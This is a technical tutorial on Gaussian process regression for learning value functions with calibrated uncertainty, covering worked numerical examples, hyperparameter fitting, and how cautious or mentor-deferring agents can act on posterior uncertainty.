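# Gaussian Process Regression for Learning Value Functions with Calibrated Uncertainty

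## How Gaussian process regression turns a few ratings into a distribution over value functions

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method for learning an unknown function from examples. Given some inputs and their observed outputs, it predicts the output for any other input, along with a standard deviation that measures how far off the prediction may be. The method comes from mining statistics, where the South African engineer Danie Krige estimated gold grades in the Witwatersrand reef from a few boreholes. The French mathematician Georges Matheron developed the theory in 1960 and named it kriging, after Krige.

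A value function gives each action, outcome or state a number for how good it is. Anyone who wants a machine to respect human values needs such a function, and one way to get it is to learn it from feedback. Feedback is expensive, so there is rarely much of it, and a function learned from little feedback will be wrong in places. Gaussian process regression gives a standard deviation for each value it predicts, and the hope is that this will be large in those places.

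### Three things called a value function

In the simplest case, a person scores a few actions, and the value function to learn gives the score that person would assign to any action. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) motivates the problem with a robot assistant that steals candy and gets a penalty. The owner wants that one penalty to discourage the robot from similar harmful acts, without having to give hundreds or thousands of rounds of feedback.

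Often people make choices without giving scores. The value function is then the reward, or utility, behind those choices, a function $u$ such that the person prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when $u(x) > u(y)$. For a finite set of options, such a function exists whenever the preferences are consistent, meaning that the person never prefers each of two options to the other, and that if $x$ is no better than $z$, and $z$ no better than $y$, then $x$ is no better than $y$. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) treats $u$ as a hidden function to infer from choices, and adds noise to some of the models because real people are not always consistent. Choices also carry less information than ratings, since doubling every value of $u$ would leave every choice unchanged.

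Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, has its own use of the term. There the value of a state is the total reward to expect from that state onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The program sees rewards arrive one at a time and never sees $V$ itself.

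With ratings, choices and reward streams alike, the task is to predict values for inputs that nobody has scored. Much of the method is also the same. Benavoli's models keep the same kind of prior and change the likelihood, which is the probability of a piece of feedback given a value function. The likelihood is simplest for numerical ratings with Gaussian noise, and in that case the distribution over value functions can be calculated exactly.

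### A probability distribution over functions

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. It differs from the common approach of choosing a formula with a few adjustable parameters and fitting them. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), defines a GP in its chapter *Regression* as a collection of random variables such that every finite subset is jointly Gaussian. For a value function, the random variables are the values $f(x)$, one for each possible action $x$.

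There may be infinitely many actions, but any actual question concerns only a finite list of them. A GP gives the values of the actions on that list a multivariate Gaussian distribution, with a vector of means and a matrix of covariances. Adding more actions to the list does not change the distribution for the ones already on it.

Two functions fix the whole distribution. The mean function is $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)]$, and the kernel, or covariance function, is

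$$k(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - m(x))(f(x') - m(x'))\right].$$

The mean function is usually zero. That costs little, as Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, points out, because one can subtract the average from the data beforehand. For ratings, zero then stands for an average action. The kernel sets how strongly the values of two actions vary together, and nearly all the substance of the model is in it. The most popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

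$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x - x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance, which measures the uncertainty about any one action's value before any ratings. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far apart two actions must be for their values to differ much. With $\ell = 1$, the values of two actions have a correlation of 0.61 at one unit apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three, so a rating is informative mainly about nearby actions.

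Functions drawn from this prior are smooth enough to be differentiated any number of times. Matérn kernels have an extra parameter that allows rougher functions, and the squared-exponential kernel is their smoothest limit. If a value function is a weighted sum of features and the uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian, the value function is also a GP, with a kernel built from the features.

In a worked example, $x$ can be a position on a line, but real actions are sentences, robot trajectories or game states. Researchers usually turn each action into a vector and measure the distance between vectors, often with a separate length-scale for each coordinate. Wynn and colleagues instead build the kernel directly from judgments of how similar two actions are. Either way, the kernel is a substantive assumption about which actions resemble each other in value. If "lend her the money" and "steal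 her money" end up close together because they share words, approval of lending will raise the predicted value of stealing.

### Conditioning on the ratings

The GP before any ratings is the prior, and the GP after taking them into account is the posterior. The step from one to the other is easiest to see with a single rating. Garnett (2023), in *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayesian Optimization*, breaks it down as follows. Take some action whose value has prior mean $\mu$ and prior standard deviation $\tau$. A rating of another action comes in, $z$ standard deviations away from what the prior led one to expect, and the correlation between that rating and the unknown value is $\rho$. The posterior mean and standard deviation are then

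$$\mu + \tau\rho z \quad\text{and}\quad \tau\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}.$$

A rating that is uncorrelated with the value leaves the estimate unchanged, while a perfectly correlated rating determines the value exactly. The surprise $z$ affects the mean but not the standard deviation.

With $n$ ratings the calculation is the same in matrix form. Suppose each rating is $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Write $K$ for the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between rated actions, and $k_*$ for the vector of kernel values between the rated actions and a new action $x_*$. With a prior mean of zero, the ratings and the unknown value $f_* = f(x_*)$ are jointly Gaussian:

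$$\begin{bmatrix} y \\ f_* \end{bmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \begin{bmatrix} K + \sigma^2 I & k_* \\ k_*^\top & k(x_*, x_*) \end{bmatrix}\right).$$

The noise appears only on the diagonal of the top-left block, because each error is independent of the other errors and of $f$.

Now subtract from $f_*$ a particular weighted sum of the ratings, and let $r$ be what is left over:

$$r = f_* - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y.$$

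The covariance of $r$ with $y$ is $k_*^\top - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(K + \sigma^2 I)$, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so learning the ratings reveals nothing about $r$. Once the ratings are in hand, $f_*$ is therefore a known number plus an independent remainder with mean zero. The known number is the posterior mean, and the variance of the remainder is the posterior variance:

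$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$\text{variance} = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

These two lines are Gaussian process regression. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the ratings. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a nonnegative term for the information in the ratings. The matrix inverse discounts redundant ratings, so two ratings of nearly identical actions count for little more than one. Computing the inverse takes most of the computation, which grows as the cube of the number of ratings.

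### Two ratings, worked in full

Put actions on a line. A person rates the action at $x = 0$ as $+1$ and the action at $x = 1$ as $-1$. Let the length-scale be 1, the prior variance 1 and the noise variance 0.1. The kernel value between the two rated actions is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, so

$$K + \sigma^2 I = \begin{bmatrix} 1.1 & 0.607 \\ 0.607 & 1.1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y = \begin{bmatrix} 2.03 \\ -2.03 \end{bmatrix}.$$

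The posterior mean at any $x$ is therefore $2.03\,[k(x, 0) - k(x, 1)]$, an upward bump centred on the liked action plus a downward bump centred on the disliked one. At $x = 0.5$, the kernel value with each rated action is 0.882, so the posterior variance is $1 - 2(0.882)^2/(1.1 + 0.607) \approx 0.087$, a standard deviation of 0.30.

| Action | Kernel value with $x=0$ | Kernel value with $x=1$ | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
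|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ (rated $+1$) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| $x = 0.5$ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.30 |
| $x = 1$ (rated $-1$) | 0.61 | 1.00 | −0.80 | 0.29 |
| $x = 1.5$ | 0.32 | 0.88 | −1.13 | 0.51 |
| $x = 3$ | 0.01 | 0.14 | −0.25 | 0.99 |
| $x = 5$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The prediction at $x = 0$ is 0.80 even though the person rated it 1. With that rating alone, the posterior mean would be 0.91 because of the noise. The nearby bad rating lowers it further, to 0.80.

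The predicted value is zero at both $x = 0.5$ and $x = 5$, so a method that returned only predictions would treat them alike. At $x = 0.5$ the zero is supported by evidence, since the action is halfway between a good one and a bad one, but at $x = 5$ there is no evidence and the zero is just the prior mean. Under a kernel whose correlations shrink with distance, such as the squared-exponential kernel, both the mean and the standard deviation of a prediction return to the prior far from the data. (If the value function is a weighted sum of features, its predictions instead keep following the fitted trend, and the standard deviation grows as the features get larger.) Returning to the prior is reasonable, but the resulting prediction shouldn't be mistaken for knowledge. An atrocity unlike anything in the data would also get a predicted value of zero. The standard deviation of 1.00 at $x = 5$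 is also an assumption, and it is badly wrong if the true values that far from the data run to −20.

Predictions overshoot the ratings before they return to the prior. Just past the disliked action, at $x = 1.5$, the predicted value is lower than either rating because the smooth function that fell between 0 and 1 keeps falling for a while. On the other side, the prediction rises above both ratings and reaches its maximum of 1.13 near $x = -0.5$, where nobody has rated the action. An agent that picked the action with the highest predicted value would pick that one, even though the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.51.

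The table's last column has a less obvious property. The ratings $y$ appear in the formula for the mean and nowhere in the formula for the variance. For fixed hyperparameters (the settings of the kernel and the noise), the uncertainty depends on which actions the person rated and is blind to what the ratings were. Suppose the person had rated both actions $+1$. The mean at $x = 0.5$ would jump from 0 to 1.03, and the standard deviation would still be 0.30. Wynn and colleagues write out this case, a new action equally similar to two rated ones, as

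$$\frac{c_*\,(y_1 + y_2)}{v + c},$$

where $c_*$ is the covariance of the new action with each rated one, $c$ is the covariance between the rated actions and $v$ is the variance of each (1.1 here, noise included). Opposite ratings cancel in the numerator, whatever their size.

The size of the ratings does not affect the stated uncertainty. Ratings of $+10$ and $-10$ lie more than nine standard deviations from what this prior predicts, so the model is plainly wrong in some way, yet the formula still returns 0.29 at $x = 0$. Rasmussen and Williams describe this independence as a property of the Gaussian distribution. It lets one calculate how much a rating would reduce the uncertainty before asking for it. But Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) point out in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* that if the GP is a poor model of the function, its variance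 can easily be a poor guide to the actual error.

A table of means and standard deviations also leaves out the covariances between actions. The posterior is a joint distribution, with a covariance for every pair of actions, and Lin singles this out as what distinguishes GP regression from most other regression methods. The covariances can matter more than the variances when choosing between actions. For example, the actions at $x = 5$ and $x = 5.1$ each have a standard deviation of 1.00, so we know nothing about how good either one is. But the standard deviation of the difference between them is only 0.10, so under this kernel they are almost certainly about equally good.

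### Uncertainty that more ratings can and cannot remove

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the feedback itself, and it remains however much data one collects. In a rating, this noise might come from a slip of the mouse, a bad mood or a hasty reading of the question.

In GP regression, the posterior variance measures epistemic uncertainty about the underlying value $f(x)$, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ measures aleatoric uncertainty. To predict the next rating someone will give, one adds the two variances. This works because the sum of two independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes in its account of the method. At $x = 0$ in the example, the posterior variance is 0.087 and the noise variance is 0.1, so a new rating has a standard deviation of 0.43.

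Suppose the person repeatedly rates only the action at $x = 0$. After $n$ ratings, the posterior variance there is $1/(1 + 10n)$. The standard deviation of the value falls from 0.30 after one rating to 0.10 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The standard deviation of the next rating falls from 0.44 to 0.33 to 0.32 at the same points, then levels off because it cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.1}$.

What counts as noise depends on the model. If two people disagree about an action, the model treats their disagreement as noise unless $x$ identifies the rater, in which case it can learn the disagreement as a pattern. Using a single $\sigma^2$ also assumes that all actions are equally hard to rate, which is doubtful for moral questions. Garnett shows that the formulas still work if the noise variance differs between inputs, provided we know how it varies.

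### What "calibrated" means

Uncertainty is calibrated when intervals contain the true value at the stated rate, so about 90% of the 90% intervals contain it. For a Gaussian, the 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations, which at $x = 0$ in the example gives 0.31 to 1.28. A single interval either contains the true value or doesn't, so calibration is a property of many predictions. Intervals are over-confident if they contain the true value less often than stated, and under-confident if they contain it more often.

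If the true value function were drawn at random from the prior and the noise were as assumed, the posterior intervals would be calibrated on average over such draws. No person's values are drawn from a squared-exponential GP, so the formulas do not guarantee calibration, and it needs to be tested on predictions that can be checked.

Checking the intervals is awkward for value functions because usually the only data to check against are more ratings, which are noisy. An interval for a new rating must therefore include the noise variance, which widens the 90% interval at $x = 0$ to between 0.09 and 1.51. Even if the model were perfect, the narrower interval for the value itself would contain only about 74% of new ratings, and someone who expected it to contain 90% would wrongly conclude that the model was over-confident.

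Calibrated predictions aren't necessarily useful. If the prior is right, a model that ignores all the ratings and predicts zero plus or minus 1.645 for every action is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose an action.

### Fitting the hyperparameters

The worked example simply assumed a length-scale, a prior variance and a noise variance. In practice people usually fit them to the same ratings by maximising the marginal likelihood. This is the probability that the model, with given hyperparameters, assigns to the ratings actually observed, averaged over all the functions in the prior. The ratings are jointly Gaussian with covariance $K + \sigma^2 I$, so its logarithm has a closed form:

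$$\log p(y \mid X) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det (K + \sigma^2 I) \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2} \log 2\pi,$$

where $X$ stands for the rated inputs. The first term rewards fit to the data. The second penalises complexity: a prior flexible enough to produce almost any set of ratings spreads its probability thinly, and gives little of it to the set that occurred. The last term is a constant. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, a set of lecture slides, concludes that Occam's razor is automatic here and that the procedure avoids overfitting.

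With only a few ratings that is too optimistic, as the two-rating example shows. Hold the prior variance and the noise at their old values and vary only the length-scale:

| Length-scale | Log marginal likelihood, ratings $+1$ and $-1$ | Log marginal likelihood, ratings $+1$ and $+1$ | Standard deviation at $x = 0.5$ | Standard deviation at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.85 | −2.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
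| 1 | −3.78 | −2.34 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 3 | −7.75 | −1.75 | 0.22 | 0.63 |

When the ratings disagree, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as the length-scale shrinks towards zero. In that limit, a rating of one action gives no information about any other, so the model does not generalise. When the ratings agree, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as the length-scale grows without bound, and the outcome is worse. In that limit, every action has the same value under the model, so two good ratings yield a prediction of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.22 for every action, including the atrocity.

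More data makes it easier to separate signal from noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated a larger dataset from a GP with length-scale 1, prior standard deviation 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. They then fixed the length-scale at a wrong value and set the other two parameters by maximizing the marginal likelihood. With the length-scale at 0.3, the fitted noise dropped to 0.00005, and the function turned sharply to follow small differences between neighbouring points. With the length-scale at 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the variation in the data as noise around a slow drift. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true settings than at either alternative, so the procedure worked here. But the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is still an estimate that depends on the length-scale, and it can be wrong.

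Pramanick and Karvonen explain that too short a length-scale makes the intervals too wide, and too long a one makes them too narrow. They also prove that the fitted length-scale does not always converge as observations are added. They consider a fixed function of one variable, observed without noise at $n$ points in an interval. If the function is bandlimited (it contains no frequencies above some limit), the fitted length-scale grows at least as fast as a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$. The same happens with leave-one-out cross-validation, which picks the settings that best predict each observation from the others. This growth is not necessarily an error, because such functions are smoother than the kernel assumes at any length-scale. It can also be very slow, as the bound rises by only about 40% between a hundred points and ten thousand.

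The ratings can affect the stated uncertainty only if the hyperparameters are fitted to them. Ratings of $+10$ and $-10$ would raise the fitted prior variance and widen the intervals everywhere. The squared-exponential kernel has one prior variance and one set of length-scales for the whole space of actions, so no choice of them can widen the intervals only around the actions with surprising ratings.

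## How posterior uncertainty shows which value weights to distrust, and how an agent can act on it

If the value function is a weighted sum of features, each weight has a standard deviation, just as each action's value does. It can stay large even when the predictions look accurate. This matters when an agent meets a new combination of features, because it then relies on the individual weights.

### From value weights to a linear kernel

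Let an action have features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_D)$ and value $f(x) = w^\top x$, where the value weights $w$ have the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_p)$. The values of any list of actions are then weighted sums of the same Gaussian variables. They are therefore jointly Gaussian, so $f$ is a GP. Its mean is zero and its kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\left[x^\top w\, w^\top x'\right] = x^\top \Sigma_p\, x'.$$

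If the weights are independent with variance 1, this is just the dot product of the two feature vectors.

Bayesian linear regression is GP regression with this linear kernel. Rasmussen and Williams derive the posterior over the weights in *Regression*. With the rated actions as the columns of a matrix $X$, it is

$$w \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sigma^{-2} A^{-1} X y,\; A^{-1}\right), \qquad A = \sigma^{-2} X X^\top + \Sigma_p^{-1}.$$

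The variance of a new action's value is $x_*^\top A^{-1} x_*$, which equals the variance from the GP's kernel formula. The weight version inverts a matrix with one row per feature, and the kernel version inverts one with one row per rating, so the version with the smaller matrix takes less computation. But the weight version also produces $A^{-1}$, the posterior covariance of the weights, which shows which combinations of weights the ratings determine well.

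### Ten cases in which honesty and kindness always go together

Suppose the two features are honesty and kindness. Each is 1 if an action shows it, −1 if the action shows the opposite, and 0 if neither applies. A person rates ten actions that are all honest and kind, so every case is $(1, 1)$, and the average rating is 1. With the prior $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and a noise variance of 0.1,

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 101 & 100 \\ 100 & 101 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5025 & -0.4975 \\ -0.4975 & 0.5025 \end{bmatrix}.$$

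Each weight has a posterior mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5025} \approx 0.71$, down from 1. The sum of the weights has variance $2(0.5025 - 0.4975) = 0.01$, so its standard deviation is 0.10. Their difference has variance $2(0.5025 + 0.4975) = 2$, the same as before any ratings.

| Action | Features | Posterior mean | Standard deviation before the ratings | Standard deviation after |
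|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and kind | $(1, 1)$ | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| Honest only | $(1, 0)$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Kind only | $(0, 1)$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Honest and unkind | $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The kernel gives the same result for the last row. The dot product of $(1, -1)$ with $(1, 1)$ is zero, so the ratings provide no information about honest, unkind actions, such as cruelly telling a friend a painful truth.

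The ratings fit equally well if honesty is worth 1 and kindness 0, if honesty is worth 0 and kindness 1, or if honesty is worth 2 and kindness −1. Even after a million more ratings of the same kind, each weight would still have a standard deviation of 0.71, because such ratings measure only the sum of the two weights. A single rating of an honest, unkind action would reduce that standard deviation to 0.16.

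Testing the model on new cases won't expose the problem if those cases are also both honest and kind, because the model will predict their ratings to within 0.10 (plus the noise in the ratings). Accuracy on such cases is therefore poor evidence that the weights are right. The posterior covariance shows the problem immediately.

When there are many features, one can look for combinations of weights whose posterior variance is still close to their prior variance. The ratings have provided almost no information about these combinations. Researchers can run the same check when they put a Bayesian linear layer, which may have thousands of weights, on top of a language model's internal features.

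The check has two limitations. The figure of 1.41 comes entirely from the prior, so it identifies a gap in the data but doesn't measure how large the error there is. The check also can't flag a feature that nobody included, such as whether the friend consented, because the model in effect fixes that feature's weight at exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

### Four ways to choose between a safe option and an uncertain one

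Now let an agent choose between two actions. Option A is honest and kind, with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1. Option B is honest and unkind but has a separate benefit known to be worth 1.3, so its mean is 1.3 and its standard deviation about 1.4. If the posterior is correct, four decision rules give these results:

| Rule | Choice | Average true value | Chance that the true value is negative |
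|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | B | 1.30 | 18% |
| Highest lower bound, $\mu - \beta\sigma$ with $\beta = 1$ | A | 1.00 | about 0 |
| Thompson sampling | B 58% of the time, A 42% | 1.18 | 10% |
| Ask a person about B, then choose | Whichever is better | 1.72, minus the cost of asking | about 0 |

Maximising the mean is the best of the three rules that don't involve asking, if only the average matters. The rule doesn't use the standard deviation, so an agent following it would still choose B if B's standard deviation were 14.

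The lower-bound rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of −0.1. Very little caution is needed to switch from B to A, since any $\beta$ above 0.23 is enough. The drawback is that, if the choice comes up repeatedly, an agent that always picks A never learns about B, even though B is more likely than not to be better.

Thompson sampling draws one value function from the posterior and takes the best action under it. Wynn and colleagues use this rule in their experiment with moral ratings. It tries uncertain options in proportion to their chance of being best, so it gathers information while acting. This is worthwhile if early mistakes are tolerable. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, object that such exploration assumes later gains can make up for early errors, which isn't true when the error is a fatal car crash.

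Under the last rule, the agent asks a person whenever the standard deviation passes a threshold, say 0.5. If the person's answer reveals B's true value, there is a 42% chance that B turns out worse than A and the agent switches to A. Asking raises the average outcome from 1.30 to 1.72, so it is worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than 0.42 on the rating scale. A threshold on $\sigma$ only roughly approximates that calculation. An option with mean −5 and standard deviation 1.4 would also trigger a question, even though no plausible answer would make the agent choose it.

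All four rules need the uncertainty of whole options. Treating each weight separately discards the covariance between weights, which can cause errors. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) describes a navigating robot that uses the posterior mean of each reward weight if the weight is certain enough, and a risk-averse value otherwise. If an agent applied this rule to honesty and kindness, with one standard deviation below the mean as the risk-averse value, each weight would become −0.21. An honest, kind action would then score −0.42, even though the ratings had put its value at 1.00 ± 0.10.

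An agent can also sample many complete reward functions and plan for the worst few. *Learning to Be Cautious* presents such an algorithm, which uses an ensemble of neural networks to represent uncertainty about the reward. Its policies were cautious in every task the researchers tried, without task-specific safety tuning.

### Averaging over value functions does not make an agent cautious

A common argument for learning a distribution over value functions is that averaging over it makes an agent safer. A single learned function may give some extreme outcome a far too high score, but other functions that fit the data equally well will probably give that outcome a low score. On this argument, an agent that maximises their average should choose less extreme outcomes.

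For a GP, though, the average of $f(x)$ over the posterior is the posterior mean, so an agent that maximises this average makes the same choices as an agent that has only the mean function and no measure of uncertainty. Rasmussen and Williams point out that, in the linear case, the posterior mean of the weights is also what ridge regression produces, a standard method that fits one set of weights and penalises large ones. The uncertainty affects an average-maximising agent only if the agent can get more information before it commits, as in the fourth rule above.

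Averaging does rule out some bad fits. The weights $(3, -2)$ match the average of the ten ratings perfectly but give an honest, unkind action a value of 5. Averaging gives that action a value of 0, although that value is the prior mean.

The prior mean has the same role in the earlier example with two ratings, $+1$ at $x = 0$ and $-1$ at $x = 1$. *What do you Mean?* (De Ath et al., 2020) compares GPs that share their data and kernel but have different constant prior means, including the smallest, average and largest values seen, which here are −1, 0 and 1. The predicted value of the liked action at $x = 0$ barely changes across these three (0.74, 0.80 or 0.86), but at $x = 5$, far from the data, it is −1, 0 or 1. The standard deviations are identical. So whether an agent that maximises predicted value avoids the unfamiliar action or seeks it out depends on a number that someone chose before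 seeing any ratings. The prior mean can also vary with $x$, and *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators* (2024) shows predictions returning to a non-constant prior mean away from the data.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a comment on michaelcohen's forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), describes a robot that encounters a lava tile absent from its training. A method that infers a distribution over rewards correctly represents the tile's reward as uncertain, but the expected reward is still 0, so the robot avoids the lava only if its planning is risk-averse.

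Averaging over a posterior that isn't Gaussian can do more harm than good. Suppose value functions with 95% of the posterior probability give a plan −10, and the other 5% give it +1,000. The average is +40.5, so the agent adopts a plan that it believes is 95% likely to be bad. Using the median would fix this example, but it would make no difference for a GP, whose median at each input equals its mean.

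*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) makes a broader objection to Stuart Armstrong's argument that properly accounting for uncertainty solves the problem of optimising a flawed measure. If a nearly correct value function is dangerous to optimise hard, a weighted average of many such functions is just another nearly correct value function. The average may withstand more optimisation, but Demski sees no reason why it would not eventually fail. The incentive to hedge is also weak, because maximising the average can mean sacrificing one function completely for moderate gains on the others. Armstrong replied that this is less likely if the true value function drops steeply whenever something important is lost and the model includes that fact. Demski agreed that such assumptions could help and suggested another, that candidate functions learned from the same data will tend to agree, which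 makes it hard to satisfy most of them while failing one entirely.

Protection far from the data therefore has to come from a low prior mean or an explicit penalty on uncertainty. The penalty is also limited, because under the squared-exponential kernel the standard deviation never exceeds its prior value. With a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 2$, no unfamiliar action can score below −2. If the only familiar option has a mean of −3, the agent will prefer an unfamiliar one, however bad it really is, so the agent also needs a safe fallback.

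### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

The forum post summarises a paper of the same title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), in which the agent can defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent is a reinforcement learner, so value here means expected future reward. It is uncertain which world-model is correct, where each world-model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. There may be infinitely many world-models, as long as they can be listed one by one.

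At each step, the agent:

1. ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the total, such as 95%;
2. finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among those models;
3. samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world;
4. defers to the mentor if the mentor's value beats the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

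The $\beta$ here is a fraction, unlike the multiplier in $\mu - \beta\sigma$, but the two kinds of caution are closely related. For the two value weights above, the most probable 95% of weight vectors form an ellipse, and an option's worst value within it is $\mu - 2.45\sigma$, or about 0.75 for option A and −2.1 for option B. The multiplier grows with the number of weights and reaches 11 for a hundred weights, so using the same 95% is much more cautious.

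Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any event $E$ that is simple enough to compute. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event.

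The proof uses a second world-model, identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which reward is zero forever. Until $E$ happens, both models fit the agent's experience equally well, so the second model's probability stays a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the second model in the set, the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero, so the agent does something else or defers. This works even if nobody knows how to describe $E$ to the agent.

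The assumptions are strong. The true world must be among the agent's models, the mentor's policy must be among its mentor-models, and every real reward must exceed some positive minimum. Avoiding a catastrophe also depends on the mentor never causing it. $\beta$ may need to be very close to 1. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 10%, then $\beta = 0.95$ guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.99999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long initial period, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

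Caution has drawbacks even if all the assumptions hold. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is also unlikely to be the first to do something wonderful. In the forum post, michaelcohen acknowledges that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism. At that level, it might never become much better than a human.

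The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5. At any level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

The agent also requires far too much computation except with very simple sets of models. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) adds a pessimistic imitation learner and a faster GP kernel, because both agents need good uncertainty estimates that take less computation.

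### Measuring unfamiliarity by distance

A GP with a squared-exponential kernel becomes more uncertain as inputs get further from the data. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses distance more directly, with an agent that asks a mentor when the current state is unlike any it has seen. The agent assumes that what it learned in one state carries over to nearby ones. Some outside help is necessary because, without trying them, no algorithm can tell which of two untried actions leads to permanent success and which to permanent disaster.

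Plaut and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's in one respect, because it compares the agent and the mentor from the same starting point. Cohen and Hutter's comparison begins wherever the agent now is, so an agent that had already ruined its situation could still meet their guarantee. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both go to zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible and no state ever recurs.

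The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. With $n$ dimensions and $T$ steps, the bound on the total shortfall grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so halving the average shortfall it guarantees takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten.

Liaw and Plaut consider an agent with no mentor. It can abstain and receive a reward of 0, or act and receive a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The reward for acting changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and acting is beneficial at the origin, which represents the most familiar input. The worst-case reward for acting therefore keeps falling with distance from the origin. If the reward at the origin is 1 and $L = 1$, the worst case is −4 at distance 5 and −20 at distance 21. The lower bound of a GP with a squared-exponential kernel levels off instead.

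They prove that an algorithm that always acts on the first input, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss if inputs can be far enough away. But the agent learns nothing when it abstains. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can both explore safely and guarantee that its average loss goes to zero. In less extreme cases, their cautious algorithm succeeds by acting only near the origin at first, although it also needs far more data as the number of dimensions increases.

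### The optimizer's curse

Uncertainty also leads an agent to expect too much when it picks the best of many options. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to rank highest if its value has been overestimated.

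Suppose several options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post by lukeprog, quotes an average of 0.85 for the highest of three estimates and about 2 for the highest of thirty. The average gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that pattern when they corrected an error in their original simulations.

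Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision. The option with the highest estimate is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally reliable, but it may not be if their reliability differs. Suppose two options have raw estimates of 1.0 and 1.3, with error standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.4, and the prior for both true values is $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$. The posterior means are then 0.99 and 0.44, so the option with the lower raw estimate is the better choice.

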